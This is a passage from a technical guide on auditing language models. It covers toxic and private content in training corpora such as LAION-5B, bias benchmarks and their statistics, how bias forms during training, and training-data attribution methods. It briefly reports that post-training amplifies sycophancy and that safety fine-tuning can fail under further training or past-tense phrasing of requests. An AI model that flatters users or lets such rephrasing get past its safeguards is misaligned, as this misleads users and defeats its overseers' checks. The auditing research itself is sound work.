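Lists of offensive words have a similar weakness. Elazar and colleagues found a listed term in only 0.01% of C4's documents, while a classifier trained to recognise toxic language flagged 5.75%. C4's creators had already applied their own word filter, so a second list was bound to match little, and an auditor who reused the filter's list would have found no matches. The filter was also uneven, leaving only 47 uses of general offensive terms but 158,000 uses of potentially offensive terms for minorities.

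### The LAION image sets

LAION-5B is a collection of about 5.8 billion links to web images with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. An auditor can search the captions like any other text. Elazar and colleagues used a classifier that flagged 1.09% of the 2.3 billion English captions, about 25 million, as toxic. *Into the LAIONs Den* (Birhane and colleagues, 2023) investigated hate in the LAION datasets.

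Captions do not describe everything in a picture. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited CommonPool, a similar collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, and found credit card and passport numbers. It estimates that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. CommonPool's creators used face-blurring software, but it missed at least 100 million faces.

The most serious finding about LAION-5B is that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, describes hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts the number at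 more than 1,000 and reports that the team found them by hashing. Software can compare an image's hash with those of known illegal images, so nobody has to look through the collection.

Random sampling would almost certainly have missed images this rare, just as it would miss the planted documents in the poisoning experiment. Hashing can check every file, but it finds only images that are already on a list. The Stanford team also checked only some of the files, so the true number of these images was probably higher.

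LAION took its datasets offline, saying it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them (Fortune, 2023). According to 404 Media, messages on LAION's public chat server show that its leaders had known since 2021 that the data might contain abuse images. The withdrawal did not remove existing copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such images, unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it.

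## Measuring bias and following it through training

After searching the corpus, the auditor has to measure how differently the model treats groups and, if checkpoints are available, find out when the difference arose. Many standard bias tests are small, and some have faults that can make a biased model look fair.

### Comparing pairs of sentences

The most widely used tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to two almost identical sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 such pairs, covering nine types of bias, including race, gender, religion, age and disability. In each pair, one sentence is about a historically disadvantaged group and the other is about an advantaged group, and only the words for the group differ. For example, one pair consists of "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the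 pairs, and five others checked each one.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* scores each sentence by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens and dividing by its length in bytes (roughly its number of characters). The model's score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, so 50% means no overall preference.

Dividing log-probability by sentence length can change which sentence a model scores higher. Suppose a model gives a 33-character sentence about old people a log-probability of −28.0, and a 35-character sentence about young people −29.5. The sentence about old people scores higher before dividing, but the sentence about young people scores higher per character, at −0.843 compared with −0.848.

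−28.0 ÷ 33 = −0.848

−29.5 ÷ 35 = −0.843

The sentence about old people is about 4.5 times as probable, but the other sentence gets the higher result, so the pair counts against the stereotype. Before comparing published scores, an auditor should check that they were calculated with the same formula.

StereoSet, a similar test, adds a meaningless third sentence. One set describes a chess player as "Asian", "Hispanic" or "fox". If a model often gives the meaningless sentence the highest probability, its language ability is too poor for its stereotype score to mean much.

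Even the neutral score of 50% needs checking. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B scored 46% on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, and only 21% on the pairs about religion. An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, so these scores mostly depend on how many tokens each word takes up. By step 20,000, the religion score had risen to 41%. The model had moved about 20 points towards stereotypes, although comparing its score with 50% would suggest a slight preference against them. The untrained score is an imperfect baseline too, because the effect of token counts fades as the model learns, so an auditor should report both baselines.

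*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the sentences in CrowS-Pairs are short and isolated, so they cannot capture bias that emerges over a longer passage. They also focus on American stereotypes, so an auditor in India or France would need different pairs. Critics also questioned the validity of some of the original pairs, which led to the revised version with 1,677 pairs.

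### How uncertain a score is

Suppose a model favours the stereotyped sentence in 60 of 100 pairs. With another 100 pairs of the same kind, the count would probably be a little different. The Wilson method estimates the range of plausible values. If p is the observed share, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96, the limits of the 95% interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

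For 60 out of 100, this gives 0.596 ± 0.094, or about 50% to 69%. The same score is much more informative on the full revised CrowS-Pairs dataset than on its 72 pairs about physical appearance.

| Pairs | Stereotyped choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 43 (60%) | 48% to 70% |
| 100 | 60 (60%) | 50% to 69% |
| 1,677 | 1,006 (60%) | 58% to 62% |

Testing many types of bias increases the risk of a false alarm. If a model has none of ten types of bias and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one interval excludes 50% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An auditor should decide in advance which types matter most, or require stronger evidence for each. The interval also doesn't account for badly written pairs, or for how training with another random seed might have changed the model.

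### Multiple-choice questions

An auditor can use BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions, with access only to a model's answers and not to its sentence probabilities. In one question, a janitor and a scientist discuss how they got their jobs, and the model has to say who failed classes in high school. The ambiguous version does not include the answer, so the model should choose the option for "cannot be determined". Another version adds the missing information.

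The bias score for ambiguous questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 ambiguous questions correctly and names a person in the other 20. If 15 of those 20 answers fit the stereotype, the bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1) = 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A model that always answered "A" would score about zero on BBQ, because the benchmark distributes the three kinds of answer almost evenly over the three letters. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2 strongly favoured certain letters, even after post-training. This may explain why their BBQ scores were near zero even though sentence-pair tests showed bias. The team also had to work around a bug in how HELM, a common testing package, identified the stereotyped answer. Before trusting a low score, an auditor should count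 how often the model chose each letter.

### Swapping names in realistic tasks

Sentence pairs and quizzes have little in common with most uses of language models. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, instead had models classify news-style sentences, for example by judging a country's diplomatic credibility. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the answer. If a country's funding claims did not hold up when its partners tried to verify them, the right answer was "not credible", whether the country was Sweden or Algeria. The researchers inserted different names into the same sentence and measured how the model's probabilities changed.

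They calculated each name's score in three steps:

1. They gave each possible answer a weight, positive if it was favourable, and averaged the weights using the model's probabilities. If "credible" counts as 1 and "not credible" as −1, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give −0.6.
2. They subtracted the average for all names in the same sentence and divided by the standard deviation. If the average is −0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the name scores +1.
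3. They averaged the results over about 1,000 sentences for each task.

The scores are relative, so a model that judged every country too harshly would not appear biased.

The audit covered 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. It tested 16 open-weight models in three languages with four prompt formats, producing 1.9 billion data points. The evidence is narrower than that total suggests, because the findings about politicians are based on 984 people. Each name appeared in about 4,000 sentences under each of 192 combinations of model, language and prompt format, giving about 768,000 data points per name.

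Left-wing and centrist politicians averaged 0.040 and right-wing ones −0.052, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Women averaged 0.075 and men −0.019. The gap between Western industrialised countries (0.277) and the Global South (−0.053) was larger. Scores also depended on the task. Israel averaged 0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on the task about whether a country had broken international law. Prompts in Chinese or Russian produced smaller scores than English ones, but in the same direction.

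GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, so the team compared the results with those from real news articles, tweets and other texts. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, names' scores on real and synthetic text correlated at 0.74 to 0.98. This is good support for the method, although GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove clues such as gender.

The right test depends on what the auditor needs to know.

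| Test | Access needed | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Probabilities | Comparing checkpoints, including early ones | Short, artificial sentences and small categories |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answers | Finished chatbots | A preference for certain letters can hide bias |
| Name swapping | Answers or probabilities | A particular use, such as screening job applicants | Scores are relative to the other names |
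| Stories and other free writing | Answers | Finding out whom the model imagines in a role | Someone has to classify the texts |

### When bias appears

Early checkpoints often give no valid answer to multiple-choice questions, so *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* relied mainly on sentence pairs. The study covered more than 780 checkpoints of models with up to 13 billion weights, drawn from several model families.

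In OLMo 2 1B, the bias scores rose most sharply during the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training. After that, the overall scores changed little, even in mid-training and post-training. The model's general language ability improved over the same early period. Across checkpoints, the bias scores correlated at between 0.80 and 0.96 with scores on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This correlation is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will be strongly correlated.

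The team's comparison with the corpus is more convincing. For each sentence pair, they used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more strongly the corpus linked the group with the stereotyped word than with its opposite. For a sentence about Italy, for example, they compared "lazy" with "diligent". They then checked whether the pairs with the largest gaps were also the ones where the model favoured the stereotype, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

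This correlation was absent at initialisation but consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. Step 2,000 is about 0.1% of the way through OLMo's pre-training and 1.4% of the way through Pythia's. OLMo's overall CrowS-Pairs score was only 48% at that point, so its preferences on individual pairs had begun to follow the corpus before the average showed any bias.

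Smaller models also picked up gender bias early. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models learned grammatical gender, such as which nouns go with "herself", between steps 100 and 1,000. At about the same time, they suddenly developed a strong preference for words referring to men.

### Changing the pronouns

A bias that appears early in training may still change later. The scores levelled off in training runs whose data were not designed to change them, and an older experiment suggests that different data can shift a bias even late in pre-training.

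In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) restarted training from saved checkpoints and repeated the last 7% of the run (21 billion tokens). They used the same texts in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

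WinoBias tests which pronoun a model links with an occupation. On this test, all four model sizes became less likely to choose the stereotyped pronoun, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs gender scores also fell, most clearly in the larger models, with little loss of general language ability. Because the original and repeated runs differed only in the pronouns, comparing them gives much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between the corpus and model bias would.

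But a model's score can move closer to 50% without the model becoming even-handed. If a test has equal numbers of typically male and typically female jobs, a model that always chose "she" would score exactly 50%. An auditor should therefore report the results for the two kinds of job separately.

### Changing the seed or the data recipe

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* also compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in random seed. Their bias scores changed in similar ways during training. By the end, the highest and lowest overall CrowS-Pairs scores were 3.94 percentage points apart, but the highest and lowest scores for physical appearance were 19.44 points apart.

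The second gap looks dramatic, but it amounts to only 14 of 72 pairs, and chance could produce one of about that size. Suppose that each of the ten models chose the stereotyped sentence at random 60% of the time. The standard deviation of their scores on 72 pairs would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 72) = 5.8 percentage points

The gap between the highest and lowest of ten such scores would average about 18 points. For all 1,677 pairs, it would average 3.7 points. Both figures are close to what the team observed, so the seeds may have affected how the models resolved borderline pairs more than how biased they were. Van der Wal and colleagues also suspect that large variation between seeds reflects unreliable tests.

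A developer cannot rely on picking a favourable seed either. The seeds that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs were not the closest on StereoSet, and their ranking changed during training.

To study the effect of data, the team tested 25 models with one billion weights, each trained on a different data recipe. Some recipes mixed two large corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions.

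| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mix | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The score did not rise or fall steadily with the mix. Removing Reddit data moved gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

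Many of these differences could be noise, because the comparison used only one model per recipe. The StereoSet score had a standard deviation of 0.84 points across seeds of Pythia 410M, so the difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points (0.84 × √2). Removing any one of the tested sources from Dolma raised the physical-appearance score on CrowS-Pairs. This is more likely because the model trained on the full corpus scored unusually low on those 72 pairs than because every source protected against this bias.

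All 25 models still favoured stereotypes in broadly similar ways. Leaving out Reddit changes the topics, dialects and style of the corpus at once, so the effect on any one bias is hard to predict. The pronoun experiment changed only the words thought to matter. For reducing a particular bias, such a targeted change is more promising than dropping whole sources, and its effect is easier to test.

### What post-training leaves in place

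Similar scores before and after post-training could hide a change in how the network arrives at them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* checked for this with activation patching, a way of finding out which parts of a network a preference depends on. For a sentence that calls Italians either lazy or diligent, it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the software records the network's internal activity and how strongly the model favours "lazy".
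2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", which weakens the preference.
3. In the patched run, it keeps the noise but restores the recorded activity at one position and layer, and measures how much of the preference returns.

If the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.08 in the patched run, the patch has restored (0.08 − 0.02) ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 75% of the lost preference. The patched part of the network therefore carries much of the information behind that preference.

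The team did this for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The same positions and layers mattered before and after post-training. Activity from a base model restored the preference in its post-trained version about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and vice versa. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences modestly. Stereotyping by profession rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

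Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One example is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every model.

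The bias profiles depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. The two base models also differ in architecture, so pre-training data may not explain the whole difference. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

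Fine-tuning could still bring out a bias that was barely visible before. On one test of logical reasoning, OLMo's bias score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after fine-tuning on its original instruction data, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50 after fine-tuning on its own. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models' scores still moved in the direction typical of their base model, so pre-training seems to have influenced the direction of the change.

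Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, depends more on post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow misleading cues of this kind. Their internal activity contains a faint trace of the tendency, and post-training amplifies that trace three- to fivefold. An auditor should not assume that every bias in a chatbot was visible in its base model.

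### Who appears in the model's writing

Post-training has a larger effect on the people a model writes about. *How far can bias go?* compared OLMo 7B with two post-trained versions by having them write about 220 occupations. It measured how far each occupation's gender balance was from an even split, so a balance of 85 to 15 scores 0.35.

The pre-training corpus scored 0.25 on average and the base model 0.35, so the model amplified the imbalance in its data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.21, and it was 0.25 after further training on preferred answers.

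Although the averages fell, the direction of the bias changed. The base model under-represented women in most occupations, while the final version over-represented them. In healthcare support, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.37, so a nearly even balance became very uneven. An auditor who saw only the average would report that post-training had reduced the bias and miss the new imbalance it had created in some jobs.

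*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* reports that in the newer OLMo 3 7B, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For a job in which the base model wrote about women half the time, the model would write about women 70%, 73% and 76% of the time after these stages.

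The stereotypes remained. The study's estimates imply that if half of the artists in the stories were women, 89% of secretaries and fewer than 1% of carpenters would be too.

Counting characters also misses differences in how the model writes about them. When the prompt specified a man, the content of the stories was more varied than the base model's after every stage of post-training. When it specified a woman, the increase in variety was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning and not significant after the later stages.

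The study is less clear about which stage caused the increase in female characters. The estimates for the three stages have wide, overlapping margins of error. The largest jump was between the base model and the first post-trained one, but the researchers also gave the base model the opening of a story to continue, whereas they asked the post-trained models to write one. *How far can bias go?* has the same weakness. An auditor could measure the effect of the prompt by giving the post-trained model both kinds of prompt.

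### Why the studies disagree about post-training

In the entity-based audit, instruction tuning reduced bias. The average size of the scores was 0.432 for base models and 0.346 for instruction-tuned ones, while the direction stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the finding that post-training changes little.

The reduction is less certain than it appears. The paper gives an effect size of 0.086, well below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. It also reports the same two averages for a different quantity, the variation between languages, and states elsewhere that the base models had the weaker scores.

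The scoring method makes the result harder to interpret. Elbouanani and colleagues divide each score by the standard deviation across names, separately for each model. If instruction tuning halved the effect of every name on every answer, the standard deviation would also halve and the scores would stay the same. A lower average therefore means that the same names were less consistently favoured from one sentence to the next, but it does not show how much less a name affected the answer.

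The studies probably disagree mostly because they measure bias differently. Sentence-pair tests compare how probable a model finds two given texts, while in story tests the model picks the character itself. Post-training teaches a model how to respond to requests, so it could change the characters in its stories while barely changing the probabilities of single sentences. The stereotyped pattern persisted in all of these studies. Carpenters were still mostly men, and right-wing politicians still scored lower than left-wing ones.

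Differences between the models may matter too. The patching experiment used models with at most 1.5 billion weights, while the entity-based audit used models with from 7 billion to more than 70 billion, and developers post-train their models on different data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the sentence-pair, story and name-swap tests on the same checkpoints. OLMo 3 would be a good candidate, since its developer has released a checkpoint from each training stage.

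### Repairing bias after training

In their 2026 paper, Biderman and colleagues criticise developers for relying on repairs after training instead of finding out why a behaviour arose. Their examples include OpenAI's hidden additions to DALL-E 2 prompts and Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas. After years of failed attempts to correct this, Google switched off the recognition of primates, and the service still could not recognise a gorilla more than a decade after the original error.

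They argue that a developer who doesn't know the cause of a behaviour cannot predict when a repair will fail. Safety fine-tuning, for instance, can break down after further training on harmless data, or when a user phrases a request in the past tense. They want researchers to learn to predict biases from early signs in training, so that developers can rebalance the data before a bias becomes established. The early rise in bias scores suggests that this monitoring would have to start almost immediately.

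The paper also sets out the case for repairing models after training. People already use these models, so waiting for a full theory of training would leave known harms in place. Current engineering methods have also produced large improvements without such a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term repairs are often necessary, but object to treating them as a substitute for understanding the cause.

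Their argument is stronger as a case for research than as advice to a developer with a biased model today. The experiments with data recipes had uneven effects on bias, and nobody has a reliable way to choose data that will produce a desired gender balance. Pre-training a large model again is expensive, and a company that uses someone else's model usually cannot do it. Post-training can at least change which people appear in a model's writing, though it may overshoot.

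How much the remaining association matters depends on how the model is used. If a company needs a chatbot to write stories with a reasonable mix of characters, a repair to its output may be enough. Relying on that repair is riskier if other developers will fine-tune the model or use its probabilities directly, because they may bypass it.

An auditor should therefore test a repaired model on tasks and prompts that the developer did not target, if possible without added instructions or filters. They should also check whether the repair removed useful abilities. Google's solution stopped the offensive label but also prevented the service from identifying actual gorillas.

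## Attributing a behaviour to particular training examples

A developer who wants to correct a bias at its source needs to know which training texts produced it. A corpus search, even with a tool like OLMoTrace, can find candidates but cannot establish cause. Training data attribution estimates how much individual examples, or groups of them, contributed to a behaviour. An auditor can use it to narrow billions of documents to a shortlist, then test the shortlist by retraining.

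### What would the model do without these examples?

Attribution means estimating how the model would behave if certain examples had been absent from its training data. The auditor has to express the behaviour as a number, such as the loss on one answer, or the average gap between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" over a set of sentences about nurses.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish two versions of the question of how a model would behave without particular training examples. In the standard version, the developer trains several new models without those examples, each with its own random seed and data order, and averages the results. In the other, which they call single-model attribution, the developer repeats the actual training run with the same starting weights and order of texts, leaving out only those examples.

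A developer planning to train a replacement model needs the average across training runs, because the seed will change anyway, while an author asking whether a novel affected the model now on sale needs the repeated run. Suppose models trained on a certain corpus give "she" an average probability of 0.80, and the released model gives it 0.83. Standard attribution can trace the 0.80 to the data, but the extra 0.03 comes from chance in that run.

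Looking only at averages can also miss an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and studies how removing data changes that distribution. In one small experiment, removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. An auditor who retrains several models should therefore report the spread of results as well as the average.

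### Why single examples are hard to test

Deleting one of the 90 "she" sentences in the nurse example lowers the best probability for "she" by only 0.001. Suppose that a change of seed typically moves a trained model's probability by 0.01 (one standard deviation). If the auditor trains R models on each version of the data, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.01 × √(2 ÷ R)

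R has to be 800 for a drop of 0.001 to be twice the standard error, so testing one sentence would take 1,600 training runs. Deleting 30 of the "she" sentences instead lowers the best probability from 0.900 to 60 ÷ 70, or 0.857. That drop of 0.043 is three times the standard error even with a single model of each kind.

Removing one document at a time can also mislead when several documents teach the same thing. If 50 documents state a fact, deleting any one of them leaves 49, so each appears to have no effect even though the model learned the fact from them. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that no small subset of examples was critical to learning the concepts it studied. Bias is likely to come from many examples too. Removing a single document is better suited to tracing a memorised passage that occurs only in that document.

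An auditor should therefore test groups of examples. A corpus has far too many possible groups to retrain the model without each one, so the auditor needs a less compute-intensive way to choose which to test.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, using only the trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives a full derivation, which is easiest to follow for a model with a single weight.

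Suppose a model has one weight, θ, its training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean of the examples, so training gives θ = 4. Retraining without the 10 gives θ = 2, a shift of −2.

To predict this shift without retraining, add a small extra weight ε to the example 10 in the average loss. At the new minimum, the slope is zero:

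(θ − 4) + ε(θ − 10) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at the starting point, where ε = 0 and θ = 4, gives

dθ/dε + (4 − 10) = 0, so dθ/dε = 6

Each of the four examples has a weight of 1/4 in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/4. The predicted shift is 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5.

The prediction is too small because it extrapolates linearly from the starting point, while the true relationship is a curve. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the loss's curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining 0.75 gives the correct −2. With a million examples, this error would be negligible for a single removal, but it grows with the share of the data removed. Removing both 3 and 10 shifts the mean by −2.5, while the two predictions add up to only −1.25.

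For a model with many weights and n training examples, the predicted change in a behaviour φ after removing example z is

(1/n) × ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The training gradient, ∇ℓ(z), has one number per weight, which measures how fast the loss on the removed example changes as that weight increases. In the toy case, it is 4 − 10 = −6.

The query gradient, ∇φ, measures how the behaviour responds to a change in each weight. If a training text changes only weights that do not affect the behaviour, the product is zero. In the toy case, φ is θ itself, so this factor is 1.

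H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces a text's influence in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrain the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, both gradients are (1, 1), and the curvatures are 10 and 0.5. The first weight contributes 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 to the product, and the second 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Without H⁻¹, each would contribute 1. In the toy case, H is 1, so the formula gives 1 × 1 × (−6) ÷ 4 = −1.5, as before.

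When φ is the loss on an answer, a positive result means removing the text would make the answer less likely, so the text supported the answer.

The derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss. Real training runs stop earlier, and many different settings of the weights fit the data. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, add that the formula ignores when an example appeared. For a chatbot, it would assume that the final weights are still optimal for pre-training text, although post-training has since changed them. In partial defence of the method, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of tracing an example's effect through a sufficiently long training run, even if the loss has many minima.

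### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 100 million weights, that makes 10¹⁶ entries, or 40 petabytes at 4 bytes each. Practical methods replace the Hessian with something smaller or avoid it.

#### Methods that use the finished model

Gradient similarity compares the gradient for the query with the gradient for each training text, and ranks the texts by how closely the two point in the same direction. This method needs the least computation, but because it leaves out the Hessian, it treats the weights with curvatures of 10 and 0.5 as equally easy to move.

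K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) estimates the curvature of each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates it with two tables of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The approximation is accurate to the extent that the inputs and these gradients are independent. EK-FAC makes another pass through the training data to correct the curvature estimates. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, the correction hardly changed the ranking of the texts.

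Storing a full gradient for every training text would take too much space, so most methods compress the gradients by random projection. The software multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list, and comparisons between the short lists roughly match those between the full gradients. *TRAK* (2023) notes that the table would occupy more than a terabyte for a model with 300 million weights and lists of 1,024 numbers, so the software generates it in blocks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves for a simplified setting that lists that are too short can hide influential texts among unrelated ones.

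The TRAK method works in four steps:

1. Train several models, or take several checkpoints.
2. Calculate the gradient of every training example in each of them.
3. Compress the gradients by random projection.
4. Combine them into a score, using the way the compressed gradients vary together in place of the Hessian.

TrackStar, introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), adapts this approach to large language models. It first divides each entry in a gradient by its typical size, so that a few very active weights do not dominate. It then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers and corrects for curvature, giving less weight to directions that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales every compressed gradient to the same magnitude. Without this scaling, long and irrelevant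 passages often ranked highest because their gradients were large.

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and its entire pre-training corpus, 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, more than 100 times the size of the text itself at 4 bytes per token.

#### Methods that follow the training run

For each step in which the model trained on a given text, TracIn multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, by the similarity between the text's gradient and the query's gradient at that step. It then adds up the results. In practice, the software uses a few checkpoints instead of every step.

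SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. This lets it estimate how much of an early text's effect remains after later training. That effect fades faster where the loss curves more sharply. An auditor could use separate segments for pre-training and post-training.

MAGIC works backwards through the recorded training run to calculate exactly how a single model's final behaviour responds to a small change in each example's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Google's Gemma-2B, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

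MAGIC became less accurate as the share of training examples removed rose towards 20%, for the same reason that the prediction for removing both 3 and 10 was too small. MAGIC also requires a training procedure whose result changes smoothly with the weight of each example, and many standard procedures need adjustment to meet that condition.

| Method | Main computing cost | What the auditor must store |
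|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | One gradient per training text and query | A compressed gradient per text |
| K-FAC | The same, plus a pass through the data to estimate curvature | Two curvature tables per layer, and usually compressed gradients |
| EK-FAC | One more pass than K-FAC | As for K-FAC, plus the corrected curvature values |
| TRAK | One gradient per text for each model or checkpoint | Compressed gradients from each one |
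| TrackStar | One gradient per text, plus a pass to estimate curvature | A compressed gradient per text (87 terabytes in the largest test) |
| TracIn | Gradients at each chosen checkpoint | Checkpoints and learning rates |
| SOURCE | About the cost of EK-FAC times the number of checkpoints (six in the tests) | Checkpoints, learning rates and curvature tables |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query | The exact data order and enough saved states to replay the run |

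The best method depends on how many questions the auditor has. Once the compressed gradients are stored, an auditor can ask thousands of questions with little extra computation, whereas MAGIC requires more computation for each one. But MAGIC can explain an average, because it only requires a single number, so an auditor could average the "she"–"he" gap over 200 sentences and run MAGIC once.

### Tests with known answers

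To check an attribution method, researchers need to know in advance which texts taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. For each question, they ranked about five million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern or fact.

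| Pattern or fact | Example | Share of the top ten that contained it (best method) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | At most 51% |
| Word order in certain questions | Which girls ran? | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
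| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse on the rest.

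A low score does not always mean the method was wrong. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it may still help a model learn to continue "the boy hurt" with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Other results look more like errors. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly, which the team attributes to scaling all gradients to the same length, since this gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

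Models often still learned a fact even when the sentences supporting it were deliberately removed from the training data. Filtering out those sentences lowered accuracy on well-documented facts by less than four percentage points, from about 20%. Similarly, a model may still pick up a stereotype from indirect evidence after an auditor deletes every sentence that states it.

These scores come from ranking texts by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. Comparing two sentences is convenient for bias audits because tests such as CrowS-Pairs already consist of paired sentences.

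#### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the model

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 factual questions. BM25 returned at least one passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the questions, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83.

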